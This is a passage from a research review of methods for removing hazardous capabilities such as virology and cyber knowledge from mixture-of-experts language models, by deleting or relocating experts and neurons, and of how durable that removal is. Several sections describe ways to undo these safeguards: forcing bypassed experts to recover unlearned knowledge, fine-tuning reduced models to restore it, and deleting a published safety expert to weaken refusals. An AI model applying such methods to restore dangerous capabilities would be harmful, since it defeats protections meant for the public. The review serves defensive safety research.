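Redundancy helps compression because almost any set of early-layer experts can be deleted with little apparent harm, but this also makes it harder to remove a chosen capability. If a developer deletes the early experts that fire on virology and the model's behavior barely changes, the remaining experts, the attention layers or later blocks may be compensating. Deleting all the possible substitutes would remove parts that other skills use. Deleting experts in the last layer has a clear effect, but Engmann and colleagues measured it on general text, so this is not evidence that the effect would be confined to one subject. An average over general text could also hide the loss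 of a rare skill that depends on a single early expert.

The same researchers tested whether routing statistics identify the experts that matter. At each of 200 token positions per test, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as frequency of use, then switched off the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic tracked importance, switching off the highest-ranked expert should have done more harm. They tried four statistics at five layers in each of three models, and none of the 60 comparisons showed a reliable effect after correction for multiple testing. The routing weight at that specific token did weakly predict the damage, but only in OLMoE's last layer.

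### Experts that fire only on images

Models that process both images and text offer a cleaner case because each token is clearly one or the other. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for vision-exclusive experts in three such models. An expert qualified if it received more than a uniform share of the image tokens and if that share was over ten times its share of the text tokens. In Qwen3-VL, 727 of 6,144 experts qualified, and together they received a quarter of all image routing.

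Deleting these experts did not badly damage vision, as it should have if frequent and exclusive use showed where a skill is located. Accuracy on a test of whether objects are present in a picture stayed at 92.5%, and accuracy on small details went from 83.3% to 84.2%. Deleting random sets of the same size did slightly more harm. The experts chosen for deletion had received informative parts of the images and produced outputs of ordinary size, but other experts could evidently do the same work.

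Ge and colleagues then deleted experts only at image positions or only at text positions, meaning the question and the answer. The table gives the average change in accuracy over five visual tests, in percentage points:

| Model | Vision-exclusive experts deleted | All experts off at image positions | All experts off at text positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −0.8 | −3.0 | −45 |
| Kimi-VL | +1.8 | −2.0 | −37 |
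| Gemma-4 | −1.0 | −25.5 | −37 |

Gemma-4 did need experts at image positions, but not its vision-exclusive ones. Reading text inside pictures needed them in all three models.

In Qwen3-VL, the experts that mattered for visual tasks were also used for text. Deleting 424 of these experts, all heavily used, lowered performance across eight visual tests by 31.5 points. Deleting them only at text positions lowered it by 30 points, and also lowered performance on a science test without images by 22 points. A developer who tried to remove vision by deleting these experts would therefore damage ordinary language ability too, and could not detect this entanglement from routing counts.

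Load balancing seems to have produced many of the exclusive experts. Kimi-VL adds a balancing bias to its routing scores, and when Ge and colleagues set this bias to zero, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53 with no change in accuracy beyond the noise. Their explanation is that image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so the easiest way to even out the load is to spread the image tokens over experts that aren't needed for text.

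### Neurons that cross expert boundaries

A skill could still sit in a definite set of parameters if the set cuts across experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the individual neurons inside the experts. A neuron's score for a domain was

$$I = \Big(\sum_t \big[p(t)\,a(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\, \lVert w \rVert,$$

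where the sum runs over the domain's tokens, $p(t)$ is the routing weight of the neuron's expert (zero if the router did not select it), $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w$ is the vector of its outgoing weights. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the layer's output.

The ranking of neurons was fairly stable within a domain. In six models, the top 6.25% of neurons for two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for different domains. These neurons clustered in certain experts, but the same experts also held important neurons for other domains, which may be why whole experts so rarely behave as modules.

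Zhou and colleagues then set the top 10% of neurons for one domain to zero and tested the model on that domain. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the losses were drastic:

| Test | Original | Random 10% zeroed | Domain's top 10% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 87.2% | 84.1% | 0.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 0.0% |
| Questions in Chinese (CMMLU) | 83.8% | 81.0% | 25.5–30.3% |

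The range for Chinese covers two neuron sets, one chosen from free text and one from multiple-choice questions. Guessing would score about 25%. In all six models, zeroing the programming neurons reduced scores on both programming tests to 0.4% or less. These are the largest effects of any study in this section, and they show that the highly ranked neurons are necessary for the matched tasks.

These results don't show that the losses are selective, because Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had zeroed. They also left neurons in the set even when other domains shared them. Among the top 6.25% of neurons, only 28–40% on average belonged to a single one of the nine text groups, and among the top 12.5%, only 19–25% did. Some of this sharing is between two formats of the same domain, such as free-text and multiple-choice mathematics, but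 a typical set of 10% must still contain many neurons that matter for something else.

The random control doesn't settle the question either, because random neurons are mostly unimportant. Zeroing them shows little about what happens when a model loses a tenth of its most active neurons. A better comparison would be to zero the mathematics neurons and test programming, or the reverse. If both skills vanished each time, the zeros in the table would mean that the model could no longer write coherent answers. Without such a test, the study provides strong evidence that the neurons are needed but only weak evidence that a developer could remove programming alone.

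A location found in this way can also go out of date. Neuron rankings from the first and last saved checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining had an average correlation of only 0.34. Gradient routing avoids this problem by fixing the location in advance.

### Unlearning aimed at chosen experts

A developer could also leave the experts in place and retrain the ones that hold the unwanted knowledge. Zhuang and colleagues first showed that standard post-hoc unlearning badly damages general ability in mixtures of experts. When they raised the loss on hazardous text in Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 42% to 30%, but general accuracy fell further, from 60% to 34%.

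This happened because the router began sending the hazardous text to different experts during unlearning. Training then damaged those experts, which had never held the hazardous knowledge, and left the original experts mostly unchanged because the text no longer reached them. Freezing the routers did not prevent this, since changes in one layer alter the input to the next layer's router.

SEUF, a method from Zhuang and colleagues, finds the experts most active on the forget data and trains only those experts and the matching parts of the router. An extra loss term keeps the router selecting them. SEUF changed 0.06% of the parameters, and Zhuang and colleagues report that it improved general performance by up to 35% and forgetting by up to 5% over the standard methods.

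Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, reply that changing one expert leaves the knowledge in the others that were active on the same text. To test for this, they devised an attack in which someone with access to the weights forces the model to use the experts that the router now avoids. The attack recovered 11% of the sensitive knowledge from models treated with earlier unlearning methods. GRIP lets training change all the experts but restricts changes to the router so that retain data keep reaching the same experts. With GRIP, the attack recovered 3%.

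Deleting the bypassed experts would block this attack but leave the knowledge in the remaining experts intact. If Zhu and colleagues are right that knowledge of a subject is spread over several of the experts active on it, neither deleting the few busiest experts nor applying unlearning only to them would remove enough of it.

### What routing frequency can show

Routing frequency can rule out experts as the source of a skill. Under the top-k formula, an expert that the router never selects on a body of text has no effect on the output, so deleting it cannot remove a skill the model uses on that text. Removing rarely used experts also tends to do little damage on average. This may explain why *FN-Prune* (2026) describes frequency as a good enough guide for moderate compression, while Engmann and colleagues found that it predicted nothing. Compression compares frequently used experts with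 rarely used ones across a corpus, whereas the audit compared experts that were all active on the same token.

Routing can also suggest which experts hold many of a domain's neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that experts with a disproportionate number of these neurons tended to receive more of the domain's tokens, with median correlations between 0.37 and 0.67.

The router may still respond to something other than the skill. Ge and colleagues gave their models pictures made of typed characters, as text. These reached the vision-exclusive experts far more often than captions did, but shuffling the characters to destroy the picture left the routing unchanged. The experts seem to respond to strings of non-linguistic characters whether or not they depict anything. However, Zhou and colleagues found that the same common tokens relied on different neurons in different domains, so vocabulary isn't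 always the whole explanation.

How often an expert fires does not show what would replace it if it were deleted. Only deleting it shows that, and a deletion test supports a claim about removal only if it also measures unrelated skills. Salomone and colleagues came closest to this standard, but they did not test any dual-use subject. Their results also apply only to models in which ordinary training determined what each expert does. Salomone and colleagues cite other work in which experts became cleanly modular because the training was designed to make them so.

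## Building or relocating experts so that they can be removed

Ordinary training rarely gives a skill its own experts, so a developer who wants removable experts has to create them. The developer can control which data each expert learns from, or add new experts to a trained model and try to move the unwanted knowledge into them.

### Experts trained on separate datasets

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed FlexOlmo, a mixture of experts for organizations that want to improve a shared model without handing over their data. They started with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Seven other datasets, including news, mathematics, code and Reddit posts, stood in for private collections.

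Each data owner gets a copy of the public model and duplicates the MLP in every block to make a second expert. The owner then trains the duplicate and a small part of the router, and freezes everything else, including the attention layers. The frozen public expert stays active in the forward pass, so the experts trained by different owners all learn to work with it. In a trial with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 over eight groups of tests, compared with 38.8 for a version without this coordinated training.

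The router computes a score for expert $i$ from the token's vector $x$:

$$s_i = r_i \cdot x + b_i$$

The vector $r_i$ is specific to that expert. It starts as an average of document embeddings from the owner's data, and the owner trains it along with the expert. The negative bias $b_i$ makes the router less likely to choose a private expert, because during training the router chose only between that expert and the public one. To join the experts, the developer puts them side by side and combines their vectors into one router. The full model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token.

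To remove a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and the matching vector. The owner's data changed nothing else, so the remaining model is the same as if that owner had never contributed. An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly, because it tunes the whole router on public text picked by a classifier that was trained on the private data to find similar text.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, and its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. But the public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model, even though the researchers had filtered news articles out of its training text. Removing an expert deletes only what its private dataset added, which in this case was a small part of the skill.

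Removing the mathematics or code expert would have been a better test, because the full model scored much higher than the public model on both mathematics (48.5 against 8.2) and programming (17.2 against 1.1). The researchers did not report removing either expert. Overlap between the datasets might also preserve a skill after its expert is removed. A model trained further on the mathematics data alone scored 15.8 on the programming tests, not far below the 21.0 of a model trained on the code data. A developer who wanted to remove programming might therefore have to delete the mathematics expert too.

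### Why reinforcement learning changes the shared layers

FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on freezing the shared layers. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that this does not work for all kinds of training. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model that can already follow instructions. As in FlexOlmo, each expert trains separately beside a frozen copy of the original MLP. The difference is that BAR unfreezes more of the network at each stage:

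| Training stage | Shared parameters that learn |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which continues pretraining on text from the domain | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | Token embeddings and the output layer |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify | All, including attention |

The mathematics and code experts go through all three stages, while tool use and safety need only supervised fine-tuning.

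The researchers unfroze these layers because freezing them kept the experts from learning properly. Tool use requires new tokens that mark function calls, and an expert trained with frozen embeddings and a frozen output layer scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 when these were trained. When the researchers froze the shared layers during reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward did not rise. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly updates knowledge, which MLPs store well, while later training also has to change broader behaviour, including patterns of attention.

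Some skills depend on this last stage more than others. The original model scored 23.6 on mathematics. Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, with attention frozen, raised this to 41.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.8. For code, reinforcement learning added only about one point, from 49.3 to 50.4. Most of the improvement in both subjects therefore came before attention changed, but a substantial part of the mathematics skill came from reinforcement learning.

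This is a problem for removal because of how BAR joins its experts. Each training run ends with its own version of the shared layers, and the joined model uses their average. If $W_0$ is an attention matrix in the original model and $\Delta_i$ is the change it underwent in run $i$, then with $k$ domains the joined model has

$$W = W_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i .$$

With four domains, deleting the mathematics expert leaves a quarter of the change that the mathematics run made to the attention layers. Nobody has measured how much skill this remainder supports. A developer could average the shared layers again without the mathematics run and then retrain the router, but only if they kept the separate runs. Retraining the router takes only 5% of the supervised fine-tuning data.

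Morrison and colleagues did not delete an expert from the finished model. They did build it up one expert at a time, which shows how the model performs when some experts are left out:

| Experts added to the original | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics, code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Mathematics, code, tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
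| All four | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each skill improves sharply when its expert is added, and the other skills hardly change. But the smaller models had never included the missing experts, so their averaged attention layers contained nothing from those experts' training. Deleting an expert from the full model would probably leave more of its skill behind.

Removing experts might also harm the skills that should stay. When the full model could use only three of its five experts for each token, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5, even though the router could still choose from all five. With four experts per token, the score was 55.1.

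Making experts removable carries a risk. If a company published the joined model, anyone who downloaded it could delete the safety expert. Without that expert, the model scored 74.9 in the safety column, which covers tests that include refusing harmful requests.

### Experts that specialize without domain labels

FlexOlmo and BAR both require training data sorted by domain. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses document boundaries instead. The words in a document are usually about the same subject, so EMO makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts.

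For each document, the router first computes its usual probabilities $p_t$ for every token $t$. It averages them over the $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router then chooses each token's active experts from the pool $\mathcal{D}$. Different documents can have different pools, and over many documents, experts that often appear together come to specialize in related subjects. For each document, the training program draws the pool size $d$ at random, from 8 to all 127 experts that the router can choose. A model trained with a fixed pool size worked poorly with subsets of any other size.

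Load balancing could undo this specialization, because balancing the load over only a few documents pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. Wang and colleagues balanced it over a much larger batch, so that different documents could use different experts.

EMO has 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. With no experts removed, it performed about as well as an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, EMO scored 42.8% and the ordinary model 42.4%. EMO was slightly worse at school mathematics, scoring 12.0% against 13.9%.

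The two models differed much more when the researchers kept only some of the experts. For each group of subjects, they ran roughly 100 to 1,400 questions, separate from the test questions, through the model. They then ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, kept the highest and discarded the rest. In a separate trial with EMO, as few as five questions were enough to choose a good subset. The approximate losses in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

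| Share of experts kept | EMO | Ordinary mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 15 |

Even with all their experts, these models scored not far above guessing. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, EMO lost about a sixth of its accuracy above chance when it kept only an eighth of its experts. Still, a small group of EMO's experts clearly holds most of what the model needs for a subject.

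EMO's experts also specialized differently from the ordinary model's. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups matched topics such as health, film reviews and US politics, while the ordinary model's groups matched grammatical categories such as prepositions and definite articles.

### Keeping a subset is different from removing one

Wang and colleagues propose that a company could disable the experts for gambling or adult content in a product for children, or restrict access to specialized biomedical knowledge. They did not test this, as all their experiments kept the experts for a subject and discarded the others.

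Showing that a group of experts is enough for a capability doesn't show that removing the group would delete that capability. If a model still answers biology questions with only 32 of its 128 experts, the other 96, together with the attention layers, might also be enough to answer them.

EMO's training gives some reason to expect this kind of overlap. Because the pool size is random, the average document can draw on about half of the experts, although each token activates only a few. The attention layers and one always-active expert learn from every document. The early layers also showed little specialization by subject. One could test for overlap directly by deleting the biology experts and measuring performance on biology and unrelated subjects, as the audits of ordinary mixtures of experts did.

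The developer also can't choose the boundaries between groups of experts. Virology might share its experts with general medicine, in which case deleting them would remove both. EMO chooses one pool of experts for each document, so a dangerous passage in a harmless document would probably train the experts chosen for that document.

EMO works best when the document rule applies throughout pretraining, but an existing model can acquire some of the same structure later. Wang and colleagues took an ordinary mixture of experts and applied the rule only during a final 50 billion tokens of training. When reduced to a quarter of its experts, this model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for the model trained with the rule from the start.

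### Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on existing models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They applied their method, REX (relocating into removable experts), to three open-weight mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The first two have 256 experts per layer and the third has 128, and each model selects eight per token.

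They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology and cybersecurity questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, on which guessing scores 25%. They used the test's accompanying collections of text on those subjects as forget data. The questions are a proxy for dangerous ability, since a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to help anyone carry out an attack.

REX has five steps:

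1. **Select.** The developer counts how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, the eight experts with the largest difference are the source experts. Using the difference avoids choosing experts that are busy on all text.
2. **Copy.** The developer copies the source experts and their router vectors to make eight new target experts per layer, which are the designated parameters. The originals stay, but the developer multiplies their parameters by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 to weaken them.
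3. **Relocate.** Training continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the target experts, and general text can update only the original ones, with the target experts switched off. Both train the router, and two extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the target experts and general tokens away from them. Attention, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen.
4. **Delete and clean up.** The developer deletes the target experts. A light round of RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on forget data, then treats the remaining experts in a few early layers.
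5. **Fine-tune and delete again.** The developer puts the target experts back, fine-tunes the whole model on ordinary instructions and deletes the target experts before release. Approved users get the complete model.

Knowledge moves from the old experts to the new ones less directly than the name suggests. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the learning rate of the target experts was zero, so they remained nearly exact copies of the source experts. The separation in these cases came from copying the experts, changing the routing and letting the hazardous knowledge fade from the originals.

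### How much of the drop comes from deletion

After the cleanup, deleting the target experts lowered WMDP accuracy by 9.5 to 48.4 points. Jin and colleagues also compared the full and reduced models on four general tests in all six settings, before and after fine-tuning. Over these 48 comparisons, the median change was 0.6 points, and 34 changes were below one point.

Some losses were larger than the median. In the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4, deletion lowered the school mathematics score by 9.5 points, as much as it lowered the WMDP score. The baseline for the comparison is also a full model that relocation and cleanup had already altered. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the reduced biology model scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU. More than half of that loss came from biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of the questions. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 86.9% to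 66.9%, so the method removed a good deal of ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

Jin and colleagues also ran each part of the method separately. The table gives WMDP accuracy before any fine-tuning:

| Model and subject | Original | Deletion only | RMU only | Deletion, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
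| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 30.9% | 29.4% |

Without the cleanup, relocation followed by deletion of the target experts lowered biology accuracy by only 1.5 to 18.9 points, leaving most of the score intact. The reduced models' low scores were largely due to RMU, which tends to suppress knowledge without removing it.

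Jin and colleagues argue that the knowledge must be in the target experts, because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But part of this gain may come from knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. RMU trained the remaining experts to scramble biology text while the target experts were absent. Once restored, the target experts process most of that text and may bypass the scrambling, which would make the other knowledge usable again. The 48.4-point difference is therefore an upper estimate of how much the target experts' knowledge contributes to the score.

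A control experiment shows that the choice of experts matters. In Intern-S2, before the cleanup, the researchers deleted eight random original experts per layer instead of the eight target experts. Over five random draws, the biology score averaged 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% before deletion. Deleting the target experts lowered it to 64.3%, and the two kinds of deletion had nearly the same effect on MMLU. The researchers ran this control in only one of the six settings. The control is also fairly weak, since eight random experts out of 256 normally process little biology, while relocation had sent most of the routing weight on biology text to the target experts. Deleting the original experts used most on biology text would be a stronger control.

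Another experiment shows how difficult it is to move knowledge that a model already has. Jin and colleagues used the gradient masks alone in Intern-S2, without the extra routing losses or the rule that switches off the target experts on general text. After deletion, the biology score was 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the full method. But the full method had already lowered the score from 84.2% to 79.4% before deletion. Deletion removed about 15 points in both cases, so the extra steps seem to have weakened the knowledge throughout the model more than they moved it.

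### Fine-tuning with and without the target experts

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the complete models on 250 million tokens of instructions with the life-science material removed. Deleting the target experts afterwards still lowered WMDP accuracy by 11.1 to 38.9 points. The complete models stayed within 2.3 to 6.0 points of an original model fine-tuned in the same way, so approved users would lose little.

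The researchers applied the same fine-tuning to models treated with nine unlearning methods, leaving out methods that had badly damaged the model. REX had the lowest WMDP accuracy in all six settings. On Qwen3.5's biology questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. The margin was much smaller in other settings, such as cybersecurity in Gemma 4, where REX finished 1.5 points below the next-best method.

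These figures describe a company that fine-tunes its model before publishing it. The target experts are present during the fine-tuning, so they can take up much of what the model learns about the hazardous subject, and the company then deletes them. Someone who downloads the published model has no target experts to attach. The researchers covered this case too, by fine-tuning the reduced model directly:

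| Model and subject | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned whole, then reduced | Reduced, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% |

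In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the biology scores in the last column nearly match those from deletion without RMU (62.9% and 64.3%). Fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU cleanup but not the effect of the deletion. The other four settings don't follow this pattern, though their scores also rose. The reduced models still scored below the unlearning methods in five of the six settings, so deletion did make the removal more durable. But the fine-tuning data deliberately excluded biology, and an attacker would choose data that included it.

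### Labels, existing models and shared layers

The four designs suit different situations:

| | FlexOlmo | BAR | EMO | REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | A separate dataset for each expert | A separate dataset for each domain | Document boundaries, plus a few examples to find the experts | Samples of hazardous and general text |
| Starting point | A finished ordinary model | A finished ordinary model | Random parameters; converting a finished model works less well | A finished mixture of experts |
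| What shared layers may hold | Whatever the public text taught | That, plus changes from later training on each domain | Something from every document | Whatever the original model learned |
| Deletion tested | News expert only | No | No | Yes, on two subjects in three models |

FlexOlmo has the strongest guarantee, but the guarantee covers removing a dataset rather than a skill. A developer who wanted to use FlexOlmo to remove virology would first have to filter virology out of the public model's training data. As with LoRA adapters, any virology the filter missed would remain after the expert was deleted, because the public model is trained before the virology expert exists.

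REX does not need a new pretraining run, but it has to deal with knowledge that has already spread through the network. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of this knowledge lies in the attention layers and shared experts, which neither relocation nor deletion changes. Their general text may also be a problem, because it came from a large collection of educational web pages that very likely includes some biology. Any hazardous material in those pages would train the parameters that the company intends to publish, as would forget data mislabelled as retain data in SGTM.

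## What deletion removes and how easily it comes back

Setting the designated parameters to zero can raise the loss on forget data for several reasons. It may remove some knowledge, remove something that every subject needs, or change the inputs to later layers so much that those layers no longer work properly. In the last two cases, a little training can bring the capability back. Fine-tuning did this to some extent in the reduced models that Jin and colleagues made with REX.

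### Deleting the virology neurons

The virology experiment of Cloud and colleagues shows how misleading the first measurement can be. They had routed 20 virology-related tokens to 640 MLP neurons. The table gives the loss on held-out text before they deleted these neurons, immediately afterwards, and after a round of repair and retraining:

| Test text | Before | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
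|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The deletion alone did more harm to the subjects the model was supposed to keep than to biology. It multiplied perplexity by about 7 on general text and by about 5.4 on biology text. A likely reason is that the mask applied only to the 20 routed tokens. Every other token trained the designated neurons along with the rest of the network, and the model came to depend on them for general text.

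Together, the 32 repair steps on general text and up to 20 retraining steps on two biology documents reversed 98% of the rise in perplexity on general text and 89% of the rise on biology. Perplexity was still 3% above its original value on general text and about 20% above it on biology.

Most of the initial jump in biology loss was therefore damage that brief training could undo. The published figures do not include the biology loss after repair but before retraining, which would help explain the recovery. If the loss fell during the 32 steps on general text, the deletion had mainly broken the network. If it fell only with training on the two biology documents, the surviving parameters probably still held much of the knowledge.

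These figures also compare the model only with itself before deletion. Without a comparison to a model never trained on virology, it is hard to say whether 0.18 is most of the possible effect or a small part of it.

A long repair could teach the model the subject again, because general web text contains some biology. SGTM and GRAM skip repair because their surviving parameters have already trained with the designated ones switched off.

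### Words that become too improbable

Because loss has no upper limit, it can exaggerate removal even when the rest of the network is undamaged. Suppose one token in every hundred of a biology text is the word "virus", and the model gave it a probability of 1.8% before the deletion, for a loss of 4. If the deletion lowers that probability to one in a billion, the loss on that word rises to 20.7. The average loss over the text then rises by 0.17, even if every other token is as easy to predict as before. This increase from a single word is nearly as large as the lasting effect in the virology experiment.

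Cloud and colleagues left out the 20 routed tokens, so those words cannot be the main cause of the lasting rise. Related but unrouted words could still be the main cause, since they could have become improbable in the same way.

The correction that Shilov and colleagues applied in their main tests of SGTM, called logit calibration, is more general. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. After the deletion, the researchers trained one extra number $b_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, 50,257 numbers in all, and added it to that token's logit in every context. The training minimized

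$$\ell = \ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}.$$

Since $b_v$ is the same everywhere, it can make "virus" more likely overall, but it contains no information about where the word belongs. In the example above, a correction that raised the word's probability to one in a thousand would reduce the rise in average loss from 0.17 to 0.03. If the model had really lost its knowledge of viruses, the loss would stay high on many other tokens too, such as words that describe what a virus does to a cell.

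Setting the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $b_v$ to zero gives the condition that the best correction satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[p_v] + 100\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[p_v] = q_{\text{forget}}(v) + 100\,q_{\text{retain}}(v)$$

Here $p_v$ is the corrected probability of token $v$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions in the text, and $q(v)$ is the token's actual frequency. Over the weighted mixture of both kinds of text, the corrected model predicts each token as often as it occurs.

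With a weight of 100, this mixture is about 99% retain text. Shilov and colleagues chose this weight so that the correction would not harm general performance. As a result, words that occur almost only in biology may remain somewhat too improbable in biology articles. The researchers applied the same correction to the filtered models, using the same forget data, so the comparison between methods should still be fair.

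Roland and colleagues calculated GRAM's compute ratios from losses they had not corrected for extreme probabilities. Such probabilities seem less likely after deletion in GRAM, because its core trains on most general text without any module attached, but a correction would have made the ratios easier to trust.

### Which words become harder to predict

In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM made the model worse at predicting a broad range of biology tokens. Shilov and colleagues found that more tokens had moderately high losses after SGTM than after either kind of filtering.

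In the three sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, GRAM's effect was more concentrated. The loss rose mostly on specialist terms, as in the sentence about nuclear fission. These terms included "latency", "expression" and "viral" in a sentence about how a herpes virus stays dormant, and "attack", "misclassify" and "instances" in one about cybersecurity. Attaching the matching module nearly eliminated the rise.

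These two results are compatible. A distribution of losses over thousands of articles doesn't show which words have the high losses, and many of the tokens with moderately high losses could be technical terms. The SGTM model had also learned much less about its forgotten subject than GRAM's core had, measured by equivalent training compute, so its effect should be broader. Three hand-picked sentences can't show how concentrated GRAM's effect is in general.

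The pattern in GRAM's sentences is also weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. MaxEnt raised the loss on the same kinds of words, yet brief fine-tuning restored most of the capability it had suppressed. Token losses show which predictions have become worse, but not whether the model lost the knowledge or changed how it uses it.

### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden knowledge

A relearning test fine-tunes the ablated model on forget data and measures how fast the capability returns. With a small sample, it tests for hidden knowledge. A few hundred documents can't teach a whole subject, so if the model improves sharply on other documents about that subject, much of the knowledge was probably still in its parameters. For comparison, a model trained on filtered data and then fine-tuned on the same sample shows how much a model can learn from the sample alone. With a large sample, the test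 measures how much data an attacker would need to teach the subject again.

Cloud and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their model of children's stories, using a sample of 64 stories about trees. When all the forget stories had labels, RMU raised the loss on tree stories the most, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect. Data filtering was the most durable method.

Expand, Route, Ablate left a higher loss than RMU after fine-tuning, but its model had been worse at these stories even before the deletion. When the researchers subtracted each model's loss before removal, the two methods were equal, so with complete labels, deleting the neurons was no more durable than RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. Applying RMU after the deletion worked better than either method alone. Routing had a clear advantage only when some labels were missing, where it was more durable than every other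 method tested, including filtering.

GRAM did better against its unlearning competitor. In the experiment with four removable story topics, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each forgotten topic. The last column of this table gives the share of the gap between the model and the baseline, whose ratio is 1, that the fine-tuning closed:

| Method | Ratio on forgotten topics | After fine-tuning | Share of gap closed |
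|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| Full branching | 0.72 | 0.81 | 30% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

GRAM recovered by almost the same amount as filtering, so this test found no evidence that its core still contained hidden knowledge of the forgotten topics. MaxEnt recovered almost completely. DEMix reached only 0.30 after fine-tuning, but it performed poorly on every kind of story, so its low ratio is not evidence of successful removal.

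Auxiliary spread, the setting that lets forget data update the core, had a large effect on what an attacker could reach. GRAM's ratio after fine-tuning was 0.78 with a spread of 0 and 0.97 with a spread of 1. Fine-tuning added less than 0.1 in both cases, so much of the difference was there before the attack.

Dividing the removable text among more topics also weakened the result. As the number of removable topics grew from 4 to 20, the ratio after fine-tuning rose, staying between about 0.71 and 0.84. The highest value was not far below the ratio of about 0.9 on the topics the model was supposed to keep.

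### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues gave their attacker far more data. They fine-tuned all the weights of their 254-million-parameter models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. Each step contained 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Method | Steps to regain the baseline's biology loss | Biology tokens |
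|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

About 137 million of the original corpus's 3.7 billion tokens, or 3.7%, came from biology articles. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology after SGTM therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the corpus contained, while after RMU it took about a tenth. RMU had changed the MLP weights in only three of the model's 16 layers, so it is not surprising that much of the knowledge survived. RMU was the only unlearning method the experiment compared with SGTM, and a more robust one might have lasted longer.

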